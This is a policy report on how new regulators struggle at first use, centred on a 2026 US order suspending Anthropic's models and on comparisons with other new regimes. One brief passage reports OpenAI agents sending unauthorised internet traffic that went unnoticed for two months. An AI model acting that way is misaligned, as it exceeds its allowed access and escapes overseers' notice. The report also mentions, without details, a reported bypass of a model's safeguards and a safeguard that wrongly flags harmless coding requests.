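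The hydropower study cannot confirm Bernstein's theory because it does not compare young agencies with old ones. But it does show that discretion is not dangerous by itself, because the outcome depends on what guides officials when the law does not. A new agency can borrow norms from an established profession. A new dam inspectorate, for example, can hire engineers who already agree on how to inspect a dam. If Reich is right that AI is an immature discipline, an AI agency has fewer norms to borrow.

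Bernstein's theory is also compatible with part of the early-period thesis. He thought young regulators were inexperienced, had vague aims and untested powers, and faced well-organised opponents. A young agency can therefore be bolder and clumsier than an old one. The greater risk might shift from misuse in its early years to failure to act later.

### The UK and US AI institutes

The UK and US AI institutes, both founded in 2023, are among the oldest government bodies for frontier AI. Neither can punish a company, so they offer only a partial test of what goes wrong when officials share few norms.

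The early years of AI oversight regimes do not fit Bernstein's picture of young regulators as crusaders. Reich believes the original US agreement on voluntary testing was not hard to negotiate, because it suited the companies. They could say someone else was checking their work, and outside tests might help them if someone sued after a disaster.

The US institute then moved closer to industry much sooner than Bernstein's theory would suggest. When the Commerce Department announced the institute's new name, CAISI, in June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". CAISI was to be industry's main government contact for testing. Slides from NIST (2026) put support for AI adoption first among its focus areas. The shift followed a change of president rather than decades of daily contact with companies, which makes capture a less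 likely explanation. A testing body also needs good contacts in the industry, and the same administration later restricted two of Anthropic's models, which a captured government would be unlikely to do.

The history of CAISI's leadership further supports the idea that norms were missing. The first director, Elizabeth Kelly, came from the White House in February 2024 and left after the change of administration. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI. Transformer reports that the White House removed him four days into the job, while *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that he was still onboarding when the department picked someone else. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, citing the Washington Post, the White House acted after realising that Burns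 had worked for Anthropic.

Yet Paul Christiano, who once led work on model alignment at OpenAI, joined the institute in April 2024 and was its head of AI safety when Burns left. An agency with a settled practice on conflicts of interest would know, before choosing a director, whether past work for a developer disqualifies a candidate. But Transformer links the removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic, and a settled practice might not have protected Burns from that.

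His successor, Chris Fall, had a very different background. He had worked at the Energy Department, the Office of Naval Research and the research organisation MITRE (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). He resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment was always meant to be temporary (*Scoop*, 2026). Arvind Raman, the head of NIST and a former engineering dean, became acting director, and ANSI's *Movers and Shakers* (2026) still listed him as such in September. The administration had lost three AI testing chiefs in about a year, according to SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year as Trump’s China AI fight reignites*.

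The technical staff were more stable than the directors. Reich said in March 2025 that most of the people hired under President Biden were still there. According to Khanna, CAISI and the UK institute jointly tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July 2026, the month Fall resigned. The people who run the tests may therefore have developed shared habits that survived several changes of leadership.

CAISI's relations with the rest of the government were less settled. No statute sets out its role, and Transformer notes that neither officials nor companies have to listen to it. Personal relationships matter in every government, but they matter more when nobody has settled whose advice should count. When the administration restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, CAISI played only a marginal part. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) describes how Susie Wiles, the president's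 chief of staff, helped reopen contact with the company, although she had not usually worked on AI policy. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) attributes the breakdown to personality clashes. A White House official blamed Anthropic's poor communication, while a source close to the company denied that Anthropic had refused to resolve the problem.

The UK institute has had some of the same disruptions. It changed its name from AI Safety Institute to AI Security Institute, and since September 2025 it has had an interim director, formerly chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. It also lacks direct regulatory powers. Even so, Transformer judges it more influential than CAISI. It works with other agencies such as the National Cyber Security Centre, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. Temporary leadership and a new name don't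 fully explain CAISI's weakness.

The UK institute may have gained from staff who already knew how the British government works, which would support the argument about norms. But it also has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, so money could explain much of the difference. None of these accounts describes employees at either institute refusing an improper instruction, which would be the most direct evidence of shared norms. Staff may never have received such an instruction, or they may have complied with one.

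## Why do design flaws appear only at first use?

A legal power can look complete for years because nobody has had to apply it. Its gaps appear when an official has to name a company, set a deadline and list the people who will lose access. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to two of its AI models, and several faults in the order became apparent within a day. A rehearsal could probably have exposed some, but not all, of them earlier.

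### How a flaw stays hidden

Suppose a new law allows a regulator to "suspend any model that poses an unacceptable risk" once its technical staff have reviewed the evidence. Legislators think the sentence is clear and vote for it. Two years later, an official needs to use this power. The company has built six smaller models from the original, and the law doesn't specify whether they count as the same model. The review needs three specialists, but the regulator has hired only one. A hospital is using the model to sort emergency calls, so the order would cut off a service that nobody meant to disrupt. And if the company fixes the problem, the law doesn't specify who can lift the suspension.

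These latent design flaws arise because the rules do not fit facts the drafters did not have, such as how companies build models or how many specialists the regulator employs. A careful proofreader would not have found any of them, because the wording itself is fine.

People who could point out a flaw often have little reason to do so. A developer who notices a gap in a draft law may prefer to save it for a future dispute. US courts decide actual disputes, so judges cannot correct an order that nobody has issued. Officials with other urgent tasks are unlikely to spend a week on a power they hope never to need.

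A flaw can also develop after drafting. A definition that fitted every product on the market in 2018 may not fit the products of 2026.

### Why experience counts in uses, not years

If a flaw shows in a share $p$ of uses, and the uses are independent of each other, the chance that officials have seen it after $n$ uses is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

For a flaw that shows in 5% of uses, this gives:

| Number of uses | Chance that the flaw has shown | Time needed at one use a week | Time needed at one use a year |
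|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1 week | 1 year |
| 10 | 40% | 10 weeks | 10 years |
| 20 | 64% | 5 months | 20 years |
| 60 | 95% | 14 months | 60 years |

An office that issues a licence every week would probably find a design flaw in its first year or so, but the same flaw in an emergency power that officials use once a year could go unnoticed for decades.

Most regulators use their mild powers far more often than their strong ones. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), a paper on who can stop a frontier AI developer, puts the ratio for bank supervisors at a thousand to one, presumably as a figure of speech. A regulator can therefore send warning letters for years without ever ordering a suspension.

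The same formula explains why the first use exposes the most flaws. Suppose a power has ten common flaws that each appear in half of all uses, and ten rare ones that each appear in 5%. The first use will expose five or six flaws on average. If officials repair every flaw they see, the fifth use will expose fewer than one new flaw on average. After ten uses, they will almost certainly have found all the common flaws, but about six of the rare ones will remain, so a tenth use without problems is weak evidence that the power has no flaws left.

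The calculation assumes that one use is much like another, which is often untrue. For example, the Commerce Department sends "is-informed" letters to tell companies privately that they need a licence for particular exports. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (Just Security, 2026) notes that the department has used these letters fairly regularly for sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. Officials could learn a lot about chips from those uses, but not what would happen if they sent a letter to a company whose product was a model that people used over the internet.

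### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes them as the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was given only to a small group of trusted partners for defending computer systems. According to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release.

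On Thursday, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, contacted senior officials after Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic. A source cited in Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat* said Jassy was responding to a government request for feedback.

On Friday 12 June, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to an Anthropic source quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), the government phoned at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. The order arrived at 5.21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). By about 10 p.m., users had lost access to Fable 5.

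The order was a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. It required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model to any destination or to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. This covered a Canadian on a work visa in Ohio and a British engineer on Anthropic's own staff. The requirement applied "until further notice", and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*.

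The order's terms allowed Americans to keep using both models. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut the models down for everyone. National Law Review pointed out that companies with Fable 5 built into their own software could lose service even if the order allowed their American staff to use it.

After two weeks of talks, Lutnick eased the order on 26 June. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his second letter, which removed the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. Fable 5 remained under the original restrictions. Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, therefore came back first, probably because officials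 could approve its users by name.

On 30 June, 18 days after the order, Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for both models (Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. In exchange, Anthropic promised to find and deal with security risks, tell officials about malicious activity and contribute to standards for later models (Stanciuc, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, 2026). Anthropic also added a safeguard that, by its own figures, blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The safeguard also flags more harmless coding requests.

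### Conflicting accounts

The government says Anthropic left it no choice. David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that officials reluctantly issued the order after he refused (Fortune, 2026). A senior White House official called the controls "a last resort" after hours of begging the company to cooperate, according to NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*.

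Officials also told Axios that Anthropic had failed to "honor" a 2 June executive order on cybersecurity. But the order created a mechanism for voluntary cooperation, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), and agencies had until August to set up a formal process for assessing models. It is hard to tell what the company was supposed to have done by 12 June.

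In its statement that day, Anthropic called the dispute a misunderstanding. It said it had received only verbal evidence, that the weakness was narrow and that other public models had similar abilities. It added that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent, fair and clear statutory process based on technical facts. After two more weeks of testing, Anthropic reported that CAISI researchers agreed its old and new safeguards were extremely strong, though this is the company's summary of their view.

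Outsiders could not judge between these accounts because the government did not publish the order. Even reporters who saw copies described it differently. Bloomberg, carried by Business Standard, reported that Lutnick gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary. Reuters, carried by Dawn, reported that he cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. Both may be right if Lutnick named a type of risk in the letter but gave no evidence for it. Hoefer (2026) noted at the time, in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, that nearly all the public information was second-hand and that much of it came from people with a stake in the dispute.

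### The limited release of GPT-5.6

Before the dispute was over, the government intervened in another release. Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before release.

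OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it opened the model to around 20 companies. The government had approved each of them, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The company had been showing officials the model for about a month but had not expected limits this strict. Quartz (2026) reports that its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees the government was approving access "customer by customer". OpenAI put it more mildly in its public announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), which said the company had "shared" the partners' participation with the government.

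OpenAI was willing to accept the arrangement once but did not want it to become the default, arguing that it kept good tools from users, businesses and the people who defend computer systems. The company called its agreement a short-term step and the best route to a broad release while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process.

In some ways the GPT-5.6 arrangement was better designed than the order of 12 June. Nobody lost a service they already relied on, and OpenAI did not have to work out its users' nationalities. The improvement may reflect what officials had learned in two weeks, or simply that OpenAI had not yet released its model.

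But the arrangement had its own flaw, because case-by-case approval needs staff. If checking each customer takes an official half a day, one official would need ten working days for 20 customers but more than 20 years for 10,000. This staffing limit might not show in a trial with 20 companies. OpenAI would also have had little to appeal against, since it had agreed to a request rather than received an order.

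### New regime or old power?

Some of the faults came from newness, and others came from using an old power for a new purpose. Two hypothetical comparisons help to distinguish them. One is a new AI regulator with a law written for AI models, and the other is the existing Commerce Department with ten years of AI cases behind it.

*Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) explains that export rules assume something moves from one country to another, but the files of Anthropic's model stay on its servers while people abroad use it remotely. Mayer Brown found three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the Commerce Department had treated remote access to software as outside its export rules. All three were still on the department's website in June 2026, and Congress was considering a bill to extend the rules to remote access. The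 department's long experience therefore counted against its order, whereas a new regulator would not have had to ask what counts as an export.

The letter also relied on a rule about military intelligence in particular countries, such as China and Russia, to restrict people from every country. Mayer Brown calls this unprecedented, although it accepts that public reports about the models' abilities gave the department some factual basis for concern. Dawn cites an export-control expert who said the department had never used the other power in the letter, which was created eight years earlier by a 2018 law on emerging technologies.

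The focus on nationality came from the old rules too. They treat giving controlled technology to a foreign employee as an export even if the employee never leaves the United States. A chip company can comply with this rule because it knows its engineers' nationalities. Anthropic said it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people, and it could not tell which of them were foreign.

Officials may have wanted the worldwide shutdown. They had spent the day asking Anthropic to take the models offline, and may have used export controls because they had no direct power to order a shutdown. The ban on Anthropic's foreign staff is a clearer example of an order that went too far. Jimmy Goodrich, a researcher at the University of California, called the order "not well thought-out" because it stopped even Canadian and British employees from doing research, according to Reuters' *Amazon voiced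 concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown*. When Lutnick first eased the order, he exempted those employees for Mythos 5, which suggests that officials saw little need to restrict them.

Other faults had more to do with the newness of AI oversight, and ten years of AI cases would probably have helped. Anthropic notes that governments have no agreed standard for how serious a safeguard weakness must be before they act. It has begun to draft one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Their proposal would score each weakness by how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps, and how easy it is to exploit and to find. With such a scale, the people on the 12 June phone calls might have argued about a score instead of who had misunderstood whom.

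The order came with no clear way to reverse it, partly because Commerce normally keeps is-informed letters private, a habit from its work on chips, and partly because it had no published procedure for AI models. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), four members of Congress from both parties asked Lutnick on 18 June which criteria he would use to lift the order and who would decide. They also asked whether the department had followed the public notice process that the 2018 law sets out for emerging technologies. A published procedure could have answered such questions in advance.

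Politics made some of these faults worse. Earlier in the year, the government had put Anthropic on a national security blacklist after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Some people therefore suspected that officials had singled the company out. The request to OpenAI two weeks later makes this less likely but does not rule it out, because Anthropic had received an order rather than a request.

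First use can expose a flaw without fixing it. The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) reports that Legion, a legal technology company that had lost access to Fable 5, sued the government on 23 June, arguing among other things that the order exceeded the government's legal authority. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* records that Legion dropped the case once access returned, so the court never ruled on whether remote access to a model is an export. Hoefer warns that one-off decisions like this order can accumulate and together act as a rule that nobody has debated. Mayer Brown suggests that the department could instead identify the technical features that worry it and publish a control based on them.

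### How rehearsal could help

Rehearsal lets officials find flaws before a real case exposes them. The cheapest kind is a tabletop exercise, in which people talk through an invented crisis and draft the documents they would need, but nothing they decide takes effect.

Suppose the Commerce Department had brought together people with different jobs in May 2026 to discuss a draft of the Anthropic order. An engineer from a developer would have asked how to identify its foreign users. A lawyer would have asked about the three opinions on remote access. A personnel manager would have asked whether foreign researchers had to stop work that evening, and somebody would have asked how the company could get the order lifted. None of these questions requires secret information. They are easier to list afterwards, but a group with the right mix of jobs would probably have raised at least two or three.

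Officials can also do trial runs on past cases. A regulator could give two teams the same file, containing only what the government knew at noon on 12 June, and ask each to decide whether to act and to draft an order. If one team suspends the model and the other only sends a letter, the legal standard is too vague. The organisers would need to disguise the case, because officials who recognise it will remember how it ended.

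A live drill goes further and switches something off, such as a test copy of a model or access for a small group of consenting users. This gives the regulator measurements that a discussion can't. In the real case, about four and a half hours passed between the order and the loss of access to Fable 5. A drill could show whether a developer can cut off access within an hour, and whether it can do so for one group of users without cutting off everyone.

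Rehearsals also help regulators find rare flaws sooner. A regulator that runs four scenarios every three months completes 60 in under four years, while a power used once a year would take 60 years to be used that often. But flaws will probably show less often in exercises than in real use. If a flaw shows in 5% of real uses but only 2.5% of exercises, the chance of having seen it is 78% after 60 exercises, compared with 95% after 60 real uses. If the flaw depends on something the exercises leave out, no number of them will reveal it.

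Regulators can also get early practice from real work. A regulator that begins with information requests, as the EU's AI Office did, can make its first mistakes where they do little harm. However, those requests do not test its power to take a model off the market.

### Should an untested stop count?

In their October 2026 paper, Rosenbacke and colleagues call the authority to stop a dangerous AI system "a claim, not a fact" if nobody has used or tested it. They propose a stricter test for any organisation that claims this authority. The organisation should name the person who decides, give the date the arrangement began and publish a number that others can check, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge. It should also show that somebody has used the stop or tested it under independent observation, or admit that nobody has.

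Rosenbacke and colleagues aim their proposal mainly at AI companies, which could start by publishing their answers to its questions, but also want governments to answer them. By their standard, the European Commission's power to restrict access to a model is only a claim until officials use or test it.

The collapse of the bank Credit Suisse in 2023 shows why holding a power is not enough. FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, had worried about the bank for years and had used many of its powers, but never the strongest. After the bank collapsed over a weekend, FINMA said that its powers also needed strengthening. Testing the strongest power earlier might have shown whether it would work, though this would not necessarily have saved the bank, because FINMA may have held back for other reasons.

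A yes-or-no version of the criterion has two weaknesses. First, one passed test is weak evidence that there are no rare flaws, since a flaw that appears in 5% of uses has a 95% chance of not appearing in any single test. Second, a regulator could be tempted to issue an unnecessary order to prove that it can. Rosenbacke and colleagues partly anticipate the second problem by warning that the number of stops is not a score.

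The US order shows how much the criterion can leave out. Commerce has now used its power to stop a frontier model, and the models went offline, but no court has confirmed that the department had the authority. A better criterion would test separately whether the stop works technically, is legal, affects only the intended people and can be reversed, and on 12 June the order met only the first of these conditions.

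### What rehearsal cannot reveal

Exercises usually begin by telling participants that something is wrong, so they don't test whether participants would notice the problem themselves, which can be harder than responding to it. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that OpenAI engineers saw some of their AI agents' unauthorised internet traffic in May 2026 but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. A regulator could likewise miss two months of warnings even if it practised suspending a system every month and did so perfectly. Unannounced tests would help a little. For example, an evaluator could plant a false incident report to see whether anyone acts on it.

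Participants also behave better in an exercise, because nothing is at stake. An official who refuses to sign an improper order in an exercise might sign a real one if the White House wanted it within 90 minutes. People are also easier to reach in an exercise, and few planners would write in a dispute like the one over reaching Amodei on 12 June. Officials had trouble getting hold of him at first and said they had been told he was at a wellness retreat, which the company called false. A person close to Anthropic said he joined the talks within about an hour and a quarter.

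Scenarios also reflect what their writers think could happen. An exercise from 2018 would probably have involved stolen computer files rather than a public service with hundreds of millions of users, so it would have missed the main problem of 2026. Regulators can reduce this risk by letting outsiders, including developers and people who want to defeat the rules, write some of the scenarios.

An exercise cannot settle a legal question, because only a court can do that in a real dispute. It also cannot show what happens if a developer refuses to comply, because a company that joins an exercise has already agreed to cooperate. Anthropic's case does not show this either, because the company obeyed an order it disagreed with.

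## What happened when other safety regulators were new?

Three recent British and European regimes worked much more slowly in their first years than their designers intended. A fourth, the UK's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, started more smoothly after a voluntary body had licensed clinics for six years, although its law contained a dangerous flaw. Newness explains part of the trouble in these cases, but poor design and a shortage of specialists probably explain more, and neither problem went away with time alone.

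### The Building Safety Regulator

The Building Safety Regulator approves construction work on high-rise residential buildings in England. Parliament created it through the Building Safety Act 2022, after 72 people died in the fire at Grenfell Tower in London. Since October 2023, most work on buildings over 18 metres tall has needed the regulator's approval before it can begin, at a checkpoint called Gateway 2. The law gives the regulator eight weeks to decide on work to an existing building and 12 weeks to decide on a new one.

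The Building Safety Regulator planned to borrow most of its experts. For each application it assembled a team from local councils, fire services and private companies, usually with a building inspector, a fire specialist and a structural engineer. The regulator said in written evidence to a House of Lords committee in September 2025 that assembling a team took five to six weeks on average. For an existing building, that left two or three of the eight weeks allowed to assess the plans.

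The regulator's forecasts were also wrong. It received more applications for work on existing buildings than expected, and each took longer to handle. Planners had assumed that partner organisations would do more than three quarters of the work on an application, but in practice the split was reversed. If the regulator's own staff did three quarters of the work instead of one quarter, they had three times the planned work on each application, in addition to the extra applications.

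The detailed regulations arrived about a year late, which delayed the guidance for applicants. Applications surged in early 2024, when the transitional arrangements ended. Then one private inspection company collapsed and another failed to register, partly because the regulator's checks had exposed weaknesses in the industry. This left the regulator with 50 unfinished or nearly finished buildings and no access to years of construction records.

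Applicants caused some of the delay. The regulator rejected 40% of Gateway 2 applications at the initial check, often because they lacked basic information. Its deputy director described worse problems in Inside Housing's *BSR is ‘preventing unsafe homes from being built’, deputy director says*. Some plans did not show that the foundations could support the building, and some applicants' own analysis showed smoke flowing into the escape routes. Stopping such plans is worth the time it takes. But the Lords committee also heard that the regulator had not made clear what a successful application looked like, according to the committee chair's speech in Westminster Brief's *The Building Safety Regulator* (2026).

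People close to the regime underestimated how long the delays would last. Speakers at an early conference said that clients were waiting more than twice the 12-week limit for approval. Judith Hackitt, whose review had led to the Act, told the same audience that she expected full capacity within three to six months (Inside Housing's *Capacity must increase at Building Safety Regulator as delays ‘causing real problems’*). In December 2025 the Lords committee was still reporting "consistent and repeated complaints" of waits of more than nine months (Tuahene, 2025, *Delays caused by Building Safety Regulator approvals leave leaseholders unsafe, say Lords*). According to Sharkey's *Beyond the BSR blame game*, construction firms put the cost of delay at £49,000 a week, though Sharkey runs a development company and has a stake in the matter. The law had been written after a cladding fire, but the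 delays kept some residents in unsafe flats for longer because removing dangerous cladding needed the same approval.

The regulator began to correct these problems in mid-2024, when it limited the initial check to five working days. The larger change was a unit, launched in August 2025, with its own inspectors and engineers. The government paid for more than a hundred extra staff and, in January 2026, moved the regulator out of the Health and Safety Executive into a body of its own (SOCOTEC). The minister argued that the move would give the regulator dedicated leadership and clearer accountability (Parallel Parliament, *Draft Building Safety Regulator (Establishment of New Body and Transfer of Functions)*, 2025).

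The results so far are good but incomplete. Between August 2025 and the summer of 2026, the approval rate at Gateway 2 rose from 39% to 91%, according to Inside Housing's *Building Safety Regulator approves seven in 10 Gateway 3 applications*. Over 12 weeks, the regulator also decided on schemes covering nearly 15,000 homes, faster than new-home applications arrived (Construction Enquirer's *BSR turns the tide as approvals outpace new home applications* (2026)). But approval of a new building took 22 weeks on average, almost twice the limit, and decisions on cladding and other repairs took more than 30. Old cases inflate these averages. Repair applications from the past year averaged 16 weeks for internal work and 22 for external work.

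The regulator's newness explains its bad forecasts, its late guidance and the confusion among applicants. A regulator with ten years of records would have known how long it takes to assemble a team. But an established regulator would also have struggled to find inspectors, because councils, fire services and companies all recruit from the same small pool. Requiring developers to submit a complete design before starting work was a choice, and the Lords committee thought it went too far. Scotland approves such projects in stages. The improvement in England also came mainly from new funding and a new way of forming teams, which the regulator's acting chief executive said cut the time needed to set one up from months to days.

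Experience helped more at the planning stage, where officials have advised on the fire safety of tall buildings since August 2021. They objected to 57% of applications in 2022, 35% in 2023 and 17% in 2024. The regulator attributes the fall partly to developers learning to consider fire safety earlier and partly to new guidance that led them to include a second staircase, so some of the improvement came from a clearer rule rather than from experience.

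By July 2026, no new-build application had reached Gateway 3, the final check before people move in.

### The EU's Medical Device Regulation

The Medical Device Regulation of 2017 tightened the EU's safety rules for products such as pacemakers and hip implants. It requires manufacturers of all but the simplest devices to get a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that a national government has authorised to check devices. Many notified bodies had years of experience under older EU rules, but they needed a new authorisation before they could certify anything under the regulation.

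*Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026), from the notified bodies' association Team-NB, reports 18 authorised bodies in 2020, 25 in 2021 and 42 in 2023. These figures overstate the system's capacity because most of the bodies were small. Of the 41 in the survey, two had each issued more than 1,000 certificates by the end of 2025, while 33 had each issued fewer than 300.

By February 2025, medical device manufacturers had submitted 28,489 applications to notified bodies and received 12,177 certificates, or 43% of the number of applications, according to GMP Compliance's *Survey of Notified Bodies on the Certification Procedure for Medical Devices*. The notified bodies had refused only 650 applications, so most of the rest were still waiting. Certifying both a product and its maker's quality system took 13 to 18 months at 60% of notified bodies and 19 to 24 months at another 29%, according to IPN's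 *New EC survey reveals slow progress in MDR and IVDR certifications*.

The EU responded by moving its deadlines. It first postponed the start of the regulation from May 2020 to May 2021 because of the pandemic. In March 2023, it extended the deadline for manufacturers of older devices from May 2024 to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the device's risk, to avoid shortages. Citeline's *Latest Numbers Show How MDR And IVDR Certificates Are Growing* notes that notified bodies had long been pressed to carry out more checks than their resources allowed.

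The extensions provided more time, but they may also have weakened manufacturers' incentive to apply. RAPS's *Team-NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates issued* reports that the number of certificates, including those for diagnostic tests, doubled in 2023 and again in 2024 but grew by only 45% in 2025. Notified bodies now employ fewer people because they have less work, even though thousands of devices still lack a certificate. One likely reason for the drop in work is that manufacturers with a later deadline can put off applying. If they all apply shortly before it, the notified bodies will face the original problem with fewer staff.

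Manufacturers, like the certifiers, were inexperienced. IPN's summary of the Commission survey attributes 39% of refusals to incomplete applications and another 26% to applications for work the notified body was not authorised to do. On average, manufacturers had the file for 58% of the processing time. More notified bodies would not have removed that part of the delay.

This case shows that a new rule can cause problems even when the organisations applying it are experienced. Many of the certifiers were experienced, but the law required them to qualify again while demand for certificates was building up. The shortage of capacity arose mainly because the regime fixed its deadlines before anyone knew how many certifiers would be ready.

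### The General Data Protection Regulation

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, is a useful comparison even though it protects privacy rather than physical safety. It gave existing authorities new powers and made them work together in a new way. When a company handles personal data in several countries, the authority in the country of its main European office leads the case. Many large technology companies have that office in Ireland, so the Irish authority leads many of the most important cases.

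The purpose was to let a company deal with one authority instead of 27 or more. The law left procedure open, so each authority kept its own national rules on matters such as when to accept a complaint. McCann FitzGerald's *New Regulation to Streamline Cross-Border GDPR Enforcement* says these differences made the system less effective. If a resident of Austria complains about a company based in Ireland, the Austrian authority receives the complaint and the Irish one investigates. If the two disagree about whether the complaint is complete, months can pass before anyone looks at what the company did.

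In November 2025, the EU adopted a law on how authorities handle cross-border GDPR cases. Authorities will have to use the same criteria for accepting complaints, show companies their provisional findings, and finish investigations within 15 months, or up to 27 in complex cases (Eubelius' *New European GDPR procedural rules for cross-border cases on the way*). The law came into force in January 2026 but will apply only from 2 April 2027 (Arthur Cox's *Cross border processing complaints*, 2025), almost nine years after the GDPR took effect.

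The law's design is the main cause of this long-running problem, because it concentrated cases in a few places without settling how the authorities should share the work. The newness of the system is a poor explanation, since national data protection authorities existed long before 2018 and years of joint work did not produce a common procedure.

The differences between authorities also resemble the problem of missing shared norms. Each authority probably had settled habits, but these differed. Legislators eventually had to write down what the authorities had not agreed among themselves. The new law keeps the lead-authority system, however, and the Building Safety Regulator's record suggests that a time limit does little to help an authority with too few staff to meet it.

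### The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) was a new and disputed technology in the early 1980s. In 1984 a government committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended a statutory body to license fertility clinics and embryo research. Parliament took six years to create one. In the meantime, the Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists set up a Voluntary Licensing Authority in March 1985. Its members normally visited a clinic before deciding whether to license it, according to AIM25's *Joint Medical Research Council and RCOG Voluntary Licensing Authority*. The authority was cheap, costing £82,000 in 1985–86 (Hansard, 1986).

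Embryo researchers had a strong reason to cooperate, because inspections were a mild burden compared with a ban. Progress Educational Trust's *How Did We Get Here* recounts that in February 1985 MPs voted 238 to 66 for a bill that would have made embryo research a crime, although the bill later ran out of parliamentary time.

The statutory Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) began work in November 1990 but did not take on its full powers until 1 August 1991 (Hansard's *Embryology authority*). It used these nine months to prepare. The voluntary body, by then called the Interim Licensing Authority, continued its work during this time, and six of its members also sat on the new authority, according to Hansard's *Human fertilisation and embryology*.

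The HFEA's first year went fairly well. In The Independent's *Sub-standard fertility clinics refused licences* (1992), its chairman reported that it had refused licences at four centres; another 153 had applied. It had also closed a clinic that used fresh sperm without testing donors for HIV, so it was willing to use its strongest power early. Some details were late. The government had not yet approved the authority's fees when it sent out application forms (HFEA's *Chair's letter*), and the rules on licence committees and appeals took effect four weeks after licensing began (*The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (Licence Committees and Appeals) Regulations 1991*).

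The serious problem was in section 33 of the Act, which protected patients' privacy by making it a crime for a doctor at a licensed clinic to tell almost anyone outside the licensing system who had received treatment. The penalty was up to two years in prison. Nobody had noticed that the ban prevented clinic doctors from telling a patient's own family doctor, even if the patient agreed. Fertility drugs occasionally cause a life-threatening reaction, and a hospital doctor who did not know about the treatment might not recognise the reaction. If a patient sued, the clinic doctor could not discuss the treatment with a lawyer either. In the Commons debate in Hansard (1992), the health minister, Tom Sackville, said that these "unforeseen consequences" had come to light through practical experience.

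Parliament corrected the problem quickly. The HFEA's chairman warned clinics about it on 18 November 1991, less than four months after licensing began, and asked the health minister to change the law. Parliament changed the law on 16 July 1992, as Campbell (1992) told clinics in *Chair's letter*. The amendment also let ministers add exceptions by regulation, with Parliament's approval. The Lord Chancellor explained in the Lords debate (Hansard, 1992) that he could not guarantee that every problem had been found.

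In the same debate, Lord Hooson said that he had first wondered why nobody had spotted the flaw, then decided that such problems were virtually impossible to foresee. That seems too generous, since a doctor and a lawyer who talked through one emergency and one lawsuit would probably have found both gaps quickly. The repair was also only partial, since practitioners writing for the Progress Educational Trust years later still called section 33 "ill conceived".

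### Did the voluntary body make the difference?

The voluntary body probably made the HFEA's first year easier. By 1991 many clinics had already applied for a licence and been inspected, and some members of the new authority had been making licensing decisions for years. This overlap eased two of the problems on Stinchcombe's list, new roles and unfamiliar colleagues.

But the HFEA had other advantages. Its field was small, with fewer than 7,000 IVF cycles in 1991 (Chain, in *The role of the regulator*). Handling 157 applicants is also far easier than handling 28,000. It could borrow norms from medicine, where doctors already accepted professional discipline. It also had nine months to prepare and a government willing to amend the law quickly. One case cannot show how much each advantage contributed.

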